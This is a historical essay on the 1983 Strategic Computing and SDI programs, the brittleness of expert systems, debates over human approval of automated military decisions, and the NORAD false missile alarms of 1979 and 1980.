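# What 1980s Military AI Programs Anticipated About Control and Failure

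## What were the 1980s programs meant to build?

In 1983 the United States began two research programs that would have given computers a large part in fighting wars, Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Strategic Computing aimed to build machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason, and to demonstrate it in military use. SDI, soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was a planned shield against nuclear missiles. Different offices ran the two programs, but they shared some technology, and many observers at the time took them for parts of one undertaking.

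Strategic Computing was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which President Eisenhower created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA mostly pays universities and companies to develop risky ideas into working demonstrations, then tries to hand them to the armed services or industry. It had been the main backer of artificial intelligence in the United States since the 1960s. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of how the program came about. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its support. The book's assessment of the program is balanced.

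### Why 1983

In the fall of 1981 Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, suggested to the agency's director, Robert Cooper, that it make a large new investment in computer research. Japan's government was then unveiling its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build computers for artificial intelligence. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and Congress feared a repeat. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

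Cooper and Kahn were less worried. They had gone to Japan to see for themselves and, according to Roland and Shiman, had come back believing that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper later admitted to using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. The Fifth Generation project is therefore a better explanation for why Congress was willing to pay than for why DARPA asked for the money.

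Kahn's own reason was that the technology seemed ready. Artificial intelligence had disappointed its backers more than once. The government stopped funding machine translation in 1966, and DARPA dropped a speech-understanding effort in the 1970s. But by the early 1980s companies were making money from expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed, and by the mid-1980s it estimated that the program saved $40 million a year. Firms were hiring students away from graduate school to build more expert systems.

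The third factor was President Reagan's military buildup. On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would seek a defense against ballistic missiles. Three weeks later DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress, and Reagan signed the bill that funded it on 8 December. By his own account, Cooper helped name both programs, which the public associated with each other.

### What Strategic Computing would build

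DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, describes the program as a stack of layers. The bottom layer consists of chips, networks and shared research equipment. The next consists of new kinds of computer, many with hundreds of processors working in parallel. These computers would run what the planners called intelligent functions: machine vision, speech recognition, the understanding of written English, and expert systems for planning and reasoning. Military applications form the top layer.

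The hardware came first because existing computers were far too slow for the purpose. In one university experiment, a robot cart used a camera to find its way down a corridor, and its computer needed 15 minutes for every meter it moved. DARPA estimated that a vehicle driving itself across country would eventually need about a trillion operations per second for vision alone. Reasonably priced computers at the time managed fewer than 100 million.

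DARPA chose three applications, roughly one for each service:

- **The autonomous land vehicle** would drive itself up to 50 kilometers cross-country, at speeds of up to 60 kilometers an hour, look over a target area and report what it found.
- **The Pilot's Associate** would ride in a fighter aircraft, talk with the pilot, watch over the aircraft's systems and take over routine chores.
- **The naval battle management system** would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group by guessing at the enemy's intentions, proposing courses of action and simulating how each might turn out.

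Battle management is the work of combining sensor data, assessing threats, choosing responses and directing forces during combat. It also matters for SDI.

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years, and gave firm figures for three of them.

| Millions of dollars, by fiscal year | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 | 15 | 27 |
| Technology base (chips, computers, intelligent functions) | 26 | 50 | 83 |
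| Infrastructure | 16 | 27 | 36 |
| Program support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 |

The vehicle, the cockpit aid and the fleet system got most of the publicity but only an eighth of the first year's money. That split reflects an argument inside the agency. Kahn wanted to fund the lower layers and let uses emerge, since nobody could predict what basic research would yield or when. Cooper had learned from Congress that a request of this size needed a clear military benefit, so he had the plan rewritten around applications, with dated milestones. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, warns against reading such documents too literally, because their writers were competing for money. The warning is fair, since the plan is better evidence of what DARPA was prepared to promise than of what its scientists privately expected. The agency spent about $1 billion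 on the program over the ten years to 1993.

### How an expert system works

All three applications depended on expert systems, so it is worth seeing one run. An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, which programmers usually gather by interviewing specialists. The inference engine is the program that matches the rules against the facts. Here is an invented system that advises a ship's crew about approaching aircraft:

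1. If an aircraft does not answer the ship's identification signal, and it is closing at more than 400 knots, then it is a threat.
2. If an aircraft is a threat, and it is within 40 kilometers, then recommend engaging it.
3. If an aircraft answers the identification signal, then it is friendly.

Suppose the radar picks up an aircraft 30 kilometers away that does not answer and is closing at 550 knots. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the rule "fires" and records in the store that the aircraft is a threat. Rule 2, which needed that fact, can now fire, and it outputs a recommendation to engage. Rule 3 does not fire, and the engine stops when no rule can add anything more. If an officer asks why, the program can print the chain of rules and radar readings that led to the result. DARPA considered this a great advantage over conventional programs, whose inner workings users could not see.

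A small propeller plane full of explosives approaches at 120 knots and does not answer the signal. It is too slow for rule 1, rule 2 cannot fire because the word "threat" is not in the store, and rule 3 needs an answer to the signal. No rule covers the case, so the program puts out nothing, which looks the same as an all-clear on the officer's screen. The same rules can also cause the opposite error. An airliner with a dead radio transponder, flying toward the ship at 450 knots, fits rule 1, and the program recommends shooting it down. A faster computer would not fix either error. This kind of failure is usually called brittleness, which means that a system performs well on the cases its designers expected and fails suddenly on slightly different ones.

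DARPA's planners described an older form of the problem, involving a radar in a recent conflict whose fixed program tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and worked out how to defeat it. Four aircraft flew in together and then split off in four directions, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but programmers at home needed several days to write it, test it and fly it out to the field.

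DARPA offered expert systems as a remedy, arguing that people could change a rule quickly. Adding a fourth rule about slow aircraft is indeed easier than rewriting a conventional program, but someone first has to think of slow aircraft or encounter one in operation. Salisbury writes that early expert systems coped only with tightly defined inputs and were hard to update and maintain, which is nearly the opposite of what DARPA hoped for.

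The size of the planned systems made this worse. Roland and Shiman report that MYCIN, a well-known medical expert system of the 1970s, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules. DARPA estimated that the naval system would need some 20,000. At MYCIN's pace, that would take more than 800 person-years, so the program also set out to automate the collection of rules. It aimed to build general-purpose expert systems as well, into which a user could load the knowledge for a particular task.

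### The missile shield and its separate sponsor

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. The most attractive time to hit it is the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, when its engines are burning brightly and it has not yet released its warheads. A defense that tried to hit missiles then, and to catch the survivors later, would have to detect launches, track many objects at once, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each warhead, check for hits and assign weapons again. This work, called battle management, would have to be done faster than any human staff could do it. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led the SDI feasibility study, and his panel devoted a whole volume of its report to computing.

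DARPA had seen the difficulty too. Its plan used missile defense as the extreme example of a military task for which "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". The agency acknowledged in the next sentence that the factors bearing on each decision would also be very complex and unpredictable, so the task that left people the least time was also among the hardest to reduce to rules.

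SDI was run by its own office, the SDI Organization, rather than by DARPA, because the White House expected the Pentagon bureaucracy to stifle it. Officials gathered existing missile-defense research from around the government, worth $1.6 billion by Roland and Shiman's count, and added $400 million of new money to bring the total past $2 billion. That was more than three times the estimated cost of Strategic Computing's first five years. Cooper doubted that the shield would work in his lifetime and was glad to move DARPA's missile-defense projects to the new office.

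Strategic Computing and SDI were separate programs, but their technology overlapped. DARPA's research on gallium arsenide, a chip material that withstands radiation better than silicon, moved from Strategic Computing to SDI in 1984. DARPA had also written that much of the hardware and software for the naval system could serve missile defense, given different data. Critics who treated the two programs as one were wrong about who ran them and who paid for them, but they had a point about the technology.

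### The critics' organization

The best-organized of those critics were the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the group's start in 1981 to an internal mailing list about nuclear war at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in California. Xerox was a likely place for such a group because the military paid for most academic computer science in the United States, and a job at Xerox was one of the few ways to do advanced work without DARPA's money. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder, knew military computing firsthand because he had started out on SAGE, a computerized air-defense system.

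Researchers from nearby Stanford University joined the discussion. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and incorporated as a nonprofit in March 1983, about two weeks before Reagan's speech. It followed the model of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an association of doctors against nuclear war, by forming local chapters, educating the public, and basing its arguments on its members' professional knowledge. In its founding statement, the group deplored the use of that knowledge for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril".

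CPSR existed before either program and had opposed the nuclear arms race from the start, so a defender of SDI could reasonably say that its members had reached their conclusion before they saw the plans. But they understood large computer systems as well as anyone did, and Finn and DuPont note that some lost opportunities because they spoke out in a field that depended on military funding. Members disagreed about whether to object on moral grounds or keep to technical ones. In its early years the group's public case was mostly technical, so later readers can check most of it without sharing the group's politics.

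### Approval, veto and absence

Much of the argument between planners and critics was about what role a person would have when a machine was ready to act. The three main possibilities differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person must approve the shot, the machine may find the target and recommend firing, but the weapon does not fire until the person approves. When a person holds a veto, the machine begins on its own and the weapon fires unless someone stops it. When the person is absent, nobody can approve or stop the particular shot, though people may have written the rules and switched the system on, perhaps months earlier.

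In DARPA's plan, the naval system clearly required human approval, since the commander had to pick a course of action before the computer drew up and sent the orders. Missile defense left people almost entirely out of the decision. The Pilot's Associate fell somewhere between, because it could start certain actions by itself, such as adjusting the controls after wing damage, if the pilot had arranged them beforehand. No application in the plan gave a person only a veto. The land vehicle was meant to scout and report, so the demonstration did not involve decisions about firing. But DARPA also listed weapons delivery among the missions such vehicles could support, and did not specify who, if anyone, would approve the shot.

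## How did planners expect people and machines to share decisions?

DARPA based the roles it gave people in its three applications on a general argument about computers in combat. The argument starts from the radar that lost four aircraft at once. DARPA took two lessons from that case. The radar's program could not handle a tactic that its designers had not foreseen, and the troops who used it could see what was wrong but could not change the program themselves.

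The planners went on from there in four steps:

1. Weapons have become faster and reach farther, so battles unfold faster, and the armed forces install more computers to keep up.
2. Battles have also become less predictable. A program with fixed logic is of little use in a situation that nobody foresaw, and commanders then have to rely on their people alone.
3. Those people already get more information than they can use. A tank or aircraft crew has to make complex decisions in very short times amid noise and violent motion, and command staffs keep growing because they have more options to weigh.
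4. Computers must therefore become able to adapt to the unexpected.

The radar example supports only part of this conclusion. The radar's users knew what the problem was, and a program they could edit in the field would have been enough to fix it. DARPA wanted such programs, but it also wanted machines that could handle unforeseen cases without help, and the example is no evidence that anyone could build those. The overload argument is stronger, but it mostly supports giving people better assistants. To justify letting a machine act alone, the planners also had to argue that people would be too slow, and they made that argument explicitly only for missile defense.

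### Three divisions of labor

The land vehicle would have had the most freedom. A person would give it a destination, limits on its route, and a mission such as reconnaissance. The vehicle would then plan a route from a stored digital map, correct the map where its sensors disagreed with it, steer around obstacles, and check its position against landmarks. On arrival it would pick out targets and report them. People would exercise judgment when they worded the goal and again when they read the report. A goal has the same weakness as a rule in an expert system, because whoever writes it has to anticipate the exceptions.

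The Pilot's Associate would work beside a person the whole time. Each pilot would train his own and decide beforehand what it could do by itself. DARPA also wanted it to do things a pilot could not, such as spotting the faint early signs of a mechanical failure. It would carry tactical advice from more experienced pilots, and some of what one associate "learned" would pass automatically to others. A pilot's associate could therefore act partly on lessons he had never taught it.

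DARPA described the fleet system in the most detail. In a battle, it would:

1. display a picture of the area, with enemy and friendly forces, the weather and the current strike plan;
2. form hypotheses about what the enemy intends, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking;
3. generate possible courses of action from past experience and from what it knows of both sides' forces;
4. run a very fast simulation of each course to project its likely outcome;
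5. rate the outcomes by how well they protect the fleet, damage the enemy and respect the rules of engagement, which are the orders that state when forces may fire;
6. wait for the commander to choose a course;
7. write the operation plan and send it out;
8. compare events with the simulation, and flag the need for a new plan if they diverge;
9. revise its own rules after each phase of the engagement, in light of the results.

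The commander makes the only decision that commits the fleet, but he bases it on what the first five steps produce. If the program mistakes a feint for the main attack, the options, simulations and ratings will all build on that mistake, and the top-rated plan will be designed for the wrong attack. The planners included a check in step 8, where a wrong guess should show up as a difference between predicted and actual events, but by then the orders have gone out. To catch the mistake earlier, the commander has to rely on the explanation in step 2 and on what he and his staff know from other sources.

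The Pentagon's worldwide command network supplied data to decision makers, but DARPA knew of no system that helped them generate options or weigh uncertainties.

### The planners' own worries

The planners acknowledged that the military was uneasy about autonomous systems. They wrote that commanders were "particularly concerned" about how such systems would behave in the shift from peace to war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly. For example, an armed vehicle might leave base under orders to fire only if fired upon. While it is out of radio contact, war could begin and the orders change, or a crisis could end and the orders change back. A human crew might at least notice that something was different and hold off.

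The problem was most extreme in missile defense, which the planners expected to leave almost entirely to automated systems, even though commanders trusted automation least there. CPSR's members read such passages as a step toward giving machines life-and-death decisions. The planners treated the difficulty as mainly technical. They argued that existing computers could not direct actions reliably in unpredictable situations, so the country needed better ones. That may have been right about driving the vehicle, but a better computer does not settle who may change the rules of engagement or how a machine should learn of the change.

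### Explanation and correction

DARPA offered the expert system's ability to explain its reasoning, and the ease of changing its rules, as a safeguard. The fleet system would explain to the commander the enemy's probable intent, the projected outcomes and the ratings. DARPA hoped that by the early 1990s the commander could discuss these explanations aloud with the machine, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

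Listing the rules that fired is enough to explain a small expert system's advice, but it does not work at the scale DARPA had in mind. The land vehicle's program was to fire 7,000 rules a second, so ten seconds of driving would produce a list of 70,000 items. Another program would have to choose what to leave out, and DARPA listed explanation among the areas where it still needed "dramatic advances". Even a perfect summary would only show the commander which rules led to the advice, so if one of them was wrong about the enemy, the explanation would repeat the error without flagging it.

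The promise of quick correction was more realistic, since a person can add a rule without rewriting the program. For the radar, the new rule might have been "if a group of aircraft splits up, then track each one separately". If the radar could tell the aircraft apart, adding that rule could have replaced several days' work at home. But the planners also wanted the fleet system to revise its own rules and the pilots' associates to exchange theirs. Their description of those steps mentions no human reviewer, so these easily changed rules could have drifted away from what users last approved.

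### The numerical targets

DARPA put figures on how large and fast these systems had to be.

| | Level in 1983 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle, navigation rules | about 2,000 in an average expert system | 6,500 |
| Land vehicle, rules fired per second | 50 to 100 | 7,000 |
| Land vehicle, instructions per second for vision | 30 to 40 million on the most powerful conventional computers | 10 to 100 billion |
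| Fleet system | no comparable system | 20,000 rules, 10 billion instructions per second |
| Expert systems in general, by the end of the program | as for the vehicle | 30,000 rules, 12,000 fired per second |

The vehicle needed about three times as many rules as an average system, but it had to apply them 70 to 140 times as fast. According to DARPA, firing one rule could take tens of thousands of machine instructions. At 10,000 instructions each, 7,000 firings a second would take 70 million instructions a second, about twice what the most powerful conventional computers could manage. The onboard computers also had to fit within 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt.

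The planners estimated the vehicle's requirements by scaling up from laboratory experiments. They cautioned that the figures for rules per second were "for comparison purposes only", since later rules would be more complex than current ones. The scaling itself is a larger source of uncertainty, because it gives a sensible estimate only if driving across country takes more rules and more speed than the laboratory problem but doesn't pose problems of a different kind.

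### Kahn, Cooper and the need for dates

The targets also reflect the disagreement between Kahn and Cooper over research and applications, which Roland and Shiman follow through successive drafts of the plan. Kahn's first version, of September 1982, mostly left specific military uses to a later program, and he expected only one or two of them to get far within six years. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would have been unnecessary if the explorers had known what they would find. Cooper wanted to know how anyone would judge success, or decide whether the job needed $600 million or $700 million. Both had a point, since researchers cannot honestly promise a discovery by a given date and Congress cannot easily oversee a program that has promised nothing specific.

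Kahn compromised in a draft of May 1983, which included a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an underwater vehicle. Cooper still thought it would not sell. That September, while Kahn was in the hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA from Xerox, rewrite it with a small team. Kahn found the result "punchy" and "inflammatory", but agreed to supply the time lines Cooper wanted if the document named no author. To get them, he asked experts, most of them researchers DARPA already supported, where their fields might be in five or ten years with enough money. They were told to be ambitious without promising the impossible.

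So the people who made the forecasts stood to gain from them. They may still have been sincere, and Cooper was not solely responsible for how bold the forecasts were. In his May draft, Kahn had predicted that machines for logical reasoning would go from 10,000 inferences a second to 100 million by 1990. That draft gave no dates for the final goals in artificial intelligence, but the October plan did. For instance, it scheduled computer vision to handle simple terrain with crude objects in 1986 and to carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment in 1992. Yet according to a July version, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", whose timing is hard to predict.

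The choice of applications was also loose. The underwater vehicle proposed in May had become a land vehicle by October, and DARPA wrote that it might change back. The planners listed eight criteria for choosing applications, including how much each would demand of the technology and whether it would involve all three services, but none concerned which decisions people should keep. The three divisions of labor are good evidence of what the planners found natural, but they did not come from a study of human control.

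### A second opinion from the Defense Science Board

In January 1983 the Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, which military uses of the new computers deserved priority. A task force led by Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, answered in the board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). Cooper sponsored the study and DARPA paid for it, so its general approval of Strategic Computing is weaker evidence than its reservations.

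The task force endorsed DARPA's three applications and added four: warfare simulation, electronic warfare, logistics and missile defense. The case for simulation exposes a gap in DARPA's plan. DARPA had estimated that the fleet system needed 20,000 rules but had not addressed who knew them. John Cushman, a retired Army general, pointed out that expert systems had worked in fields such as medicine, where specialists had long practical experience. Modern warfare on land, at sea and in the air had no real experts, because nobody had fought such a war. Cushman wanted commanders to gain the experience in realistic simulations first, so that programmers could then interview them.

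Lederberg's task force also warned that no one knew exactly how to do three things: give a land vehicle vision, let a pilot and a computer converse freely, and have a computer understand a changing battle. Each of DARPA's applications depended on one of them. The task force did not consider computer speed the main obstacle. A laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to respond, whereas a life-or-death system might need 10,000 rules and have one second to respond. Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to produce, and at that price the fleet system's rules would cost $20 million. The task force remarked dryly that the work required "nothing more than" a full rational understanding of the human behavior to be copied.

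Two members went further. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's best-known operating software, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable" (quoted in Roland and Shiman). He would have spent the money on cheap, powerful microcomputers for use throughout the services. Robert Everett, president of the MITRE Corporation and one of the engineers behind SAGE, doubted that a thousandfold increase in computing power would help much before people understood the problems better. SAGE had run air defense on fewer than 100,000 instructions a second, a hundred-thousandth of what DARPA wanted for the fleet. Everett trusted people who asked for more capacity after doing useful work with existing equipment, but lost confidence in those who told him they could do nothing useful without the new machine.

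Everett also described the fleet commander's position more clearly than DARPA had. He wrote that the decision maker in any command system deals with a model of the situation rather than directly with the sensors, and gets into trouble when the model is wrong. He thought the best early use of machine intelligence was to replace lower-level staff and support personnel.

The task force as a whole stated that "computers are decision-aids, not weapons". But in a signed appendix to the same report, Charles Herzfeld and two colleagues proposed an unmanned aircraft that would loiter over the battlefield and independently attack valuable targets, and a land vehicle that would find, identify and attack them. Perry and Adams, who wrote the appendix on missile defense, said the computers must be able to operate without human intervention once someone had enabled them. They suggested putting the rules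 of engagement into an expert system so that people could change the rules as world tensions rose or fell. The task force's members could not agree on the combat value of autonomous vehicles and recommended a separate study of each type.

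## Why did critics think automation would make errors harder to stop?

Lederberg's task force doubted that the technology would be ready in time, while three members of CPSR worried about what would happen once commanders relied on it. The three were Severo Ornstein, the co-founder who had worked on SAGE; Brian Smith, the group's first president; and Lucy Suchman, who, according to Finn and DuPont, often led its internal debates about whether to base its arguments on morality or engineering. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, published their assessment of DARPA's plan in February 1985, and the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it that spring.

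The authors objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations. They did not object to the new chips and parallel computers, or to military projects as such, and they called artificial intelligence an important technology.

### Three trends that feed one another

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman started from three trends in modern warfare:

1. Weapons are becoming more powerful, so any action, intended or not, can do more damage.
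2. Planning and execution are moving further apart in time and space, so armed forces depend on large, complex and indirect systems to carry information and orders.
3. Battles are getting faster, so a miscalculation can have enormous consequences before anyone can bring them under control.

The danger comes from combining rules written in advance with little time to check them and actions that cannot be undone. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that mistakes a research rocket for an attacking missile. If she were on duty when the rocket went up, she would probably see what had happened. But the officer on duty, months later and a thousand miles away, sees only the word "attack". He could telephone and ask if he had a day, but in five minutes he may not reach anyone who knows. If he launches nuclear missiles in response, he cannot call them back.

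DARPA's planners had also started from the speed of battle, so they and the critics disagreed less about the trends than about whether automation would help. Speed alone is a reason to want computers, because a machine that sorts sensor data quickly gives people more time to think. The gap between planning and execution is a better reason to distrust them. A machine acting on stored rules carries out a decision that people made when they wrote the rules, perhaps years earlier, and nobody reconsiders that decision when the machine acts. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to machines that make decisions than to those that only give people information.

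### Decisions that nobody can make reliably

DARPA argued that the country needed better computers because neither existing computers nor unaided people could cope with modern battles. That argument assumes that a reliable decision is possible, and critics replied that there may be no way to reach one, "with computers or with humans".

For example, a commander might have four minutes and one ambiguous satellite report. Radar could confirm or refute the report, but it detects an intercontinental missile several minutes later than satellites do. A computer a thousand times faster would reach a conclusion sooner, but it would still have only the same report to analyze.

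A defender of automation could answer that someone has to decide anyway, and that a machine might be wrong less often than a frightened officer with four minutes. The critics did not show otherwise. They worried that the promise of reliable machines would give policymakers and the public a false sense of security.

The critics also read DARPA's plan uncharitably in places. They wrote that DARPA meant automatic systems to control strategic weapons and quoted the plan's passage on missile defense as proof, though none of the plan's three applications gave a computer control of nuclear weapons. But they were right that DARPA offered no argument that automating missile defense would be safe.

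### Why common sense resists rules

DARPA hoped that expert systems would codify common sense along with specialist knowledge. Critics doubted they could, and used an everyday example to explain why. When you give a friend directions to your house, you don't include instructions for a fallen tree, an accident or a flat tire. You count on your friend to cope, using knowledge that neither of you could have listed beforehand.

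Common sense is hard to write down as rules because almost any piece of experience may turn out to matter, so the list has no natural end. People also rarely notice that they are using it, so they don't mention it when a programmer interviews them. An air-defense officer might explain how he judges speed and identification signals but never think to mention that a plane towing an advertising banner is harmless. The paper concluded that existing expert systems lacked "the common sense of even a small child" and that unforeseen events could set off bizarre reactions.

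This argument is persuasive about rules that people write down, the main method DARPA proposed, but it has less force against a machine that acquires background knowledge in some other way. The critics also claimed, more broadly, that any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. But people have limits too, so the useful comparison is between their range and the computer's.

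The authors also explained why officials might not hear about these limits. Researchers competing for money had promised too much, as with the automatic translation that many people expected in the 1950s. When a program failed to "reason" or "understand", researchers tended to redefine the word to fit what the program did. An official who took the word in its ordinary sense would then expect too much. The authors cited as an example Cooper's suggestion to senators in April 1984 that technology might keep a president from making a mistake.

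### The false alarms

The authors took their evidence from the system that warned of nuclear attack. They mentioned false alarms with causes including a flock of geese and a moonrise. The moonrise alarm occurred in 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The two most serious false alarms were more recent.

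The warnings went through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that watched for attacks on North America. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites scanned for the heat of rocket engines, and radars then scanned for the missiles themselves. NORAD's computers analyzed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one in the Pentagon and one belonging to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers could compare it with NORAD's results.

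Duty officers routinely dealt with doubtful signals. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, on top of 1,544 about other events. Since the start of that year there had also been four of the more serious "threat assessment conferences," which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A falling rocket body caused one, a Soviet training launch caused another, and faults inside the warning system caused the other two. The final stage, a conference that included the president, had never taken place.

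On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test. According to *721st msg*, the U.S. Space Force's page on its Cheyenne Mountain unit, NORAD had scheduled a trial of new warning software with a simulated world war on an off-line backup system, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Ornstein and his co-authors blamed an operator who had put a training tape on the wrong drive, much as newspapers had reported. The National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

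Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter in a memorandum that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. According to the memorandum, which the White House aide William Odom passed on as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

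On **3 and 6 June 1980**, the fault was in the messages NORAD sent out. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the same message it would use in a real attack, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip began to replace some zeros with 2s at random, so "000" might become "002" or "200". NORAD's staff did not notice, because their own screens got the data by another route.

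At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines, a precaution it took even when the data were doubtful, because an attack could destroy planes on the ground. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that SAC's count rose to 200 and then 2,020. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for the first 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles and soon afterward 220, all of which had supposedly landed already.

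According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the order of a real attack, and the command posts were getting different numbers. Even so, the Pacific Command's emergency command plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

NORAD added software to catch the error if it recurred. On 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the 2s came back. The new software did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

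One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was called in the night and told that about 250 missiles were on the way, then called again and told there were 2,200. According to Robert Gates, later CIA director, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at 2:26 in the morning, which fits a call in the night.

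### Did the alarms support the critics?

Officials found the false alarms reassuring. Brown told Carter after the first one that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. People had recognized the machine's mistake, and senior leaders controlled the many further steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the false messages as having "nearly caused an international crisis".

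Ornstein, Smith and Suchman agreed that people had caught the errors, but pointed out that so far there had always been enough time to do so. This is the best-supported part of their case. A defense that has to hit missiles during the boost phase would leave no one six minutes to check whether the missiles exist. The officers who caught the earlier errors also had independent sensors to consult, and no machine was about to fire while they checked.

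The alarms give weaker support to the critics' point about common sense. People caught the errors mainly by comparing NORAD's output with the sensor data. Engineers had designed the system to allow that comparison, though they hadn't foreseen a stray simulation or a bad chip. A computer could make the same comparison in a fraction of a second. NORAD later automated part of it by adding programs that checked each outgoing message against the data that had gone into it, but its first automatic check had failed within three days. The officers' judgment that the numbers didn't make sense as an attack is closer to what the critics meant, and harder to write as a rule.

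Evidence that the government kept secret at the time mostly supports the critics. Brown told Carter about an earlier alarm, on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. He admitted that the June incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and later reported that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. He also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. The CPSR paper does not discuss that danger, which a defender of automation could cite against the critics, since repeated false alarms would not make a machine start ignoring them.

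The timing of the November warning was also lucky. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, argues that people doubted it from the start partly because tension with the Soviet Union was low. Tension was low only compared with a crisis, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that officials might have launched bombers, or worse, if the alarm had come during serious tension or alongside a Soviet missile test.

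Reporters asked the Pentagon whether American precautions could alarm Soviet duty officers and start a chain reaction. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. In such a chain reaction, each side would be responding to real moves by the other, so rechecking the sensors would not expose the original error. The incidents of 1979 and 1980 did not test whether people could stop an error once it had set off this kind of reaction.

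The GAO warned in 1981 that no system could cover all exceptions, and in September 1985 it found that false events were still occurring despite NORAD's repairs.

### DARPA's answer and Stefik's verdict

DARPA had made its case to Congress almost a year before the assessment appeared. Ron Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, copied a trade-press report of Cooper's testimony to an online discussion group. Cooper repeated the plan's argument for more adaptable computers and added that they would manage the flow of information, leaving commanders free to focus on larger strategic issues. Pentagon officials told Congress that "men and computers will operate as collaborators".

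Cooper's answer is a good one for the fleet system and the Pilot's Associate. Overloaded officers make mistakes too, and a machine that clears away routine data gives them more time to catch errors. But the false alarms show that such a machine must not clear away the data officers need to check its output. In June 1980 the officers could doubt the computer because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as its output. A system that merged everything into a single picture could have hidden the discrepancy. Cooper's answer also does little for missile defense, where the commander might have no time to catch errors.

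Jon Jacky, who opposed the program, calls the Defense Department's responses to criticism "blustering" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from 1985 to 1987. The word does not fit this part of Cooper's testimony, which contains a real argument.

Mark Stefik, an artificial-intelligence researcher at the Xerox center where CPSR had begun, assessed the program in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), published in the same journal five months after the CPSR authors' article. His article describes the program as ambitious, "flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". Those are faults in how DARPA planned its research, and the overscheduling recalls the dated milestones that Cooper had insisted on. Stefik and the CPSR authors could both be right, because the CPSR authors did not object to the underlying chips and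 computers, and a sound research program can still produce machines that a government should not trust with certain decisions.

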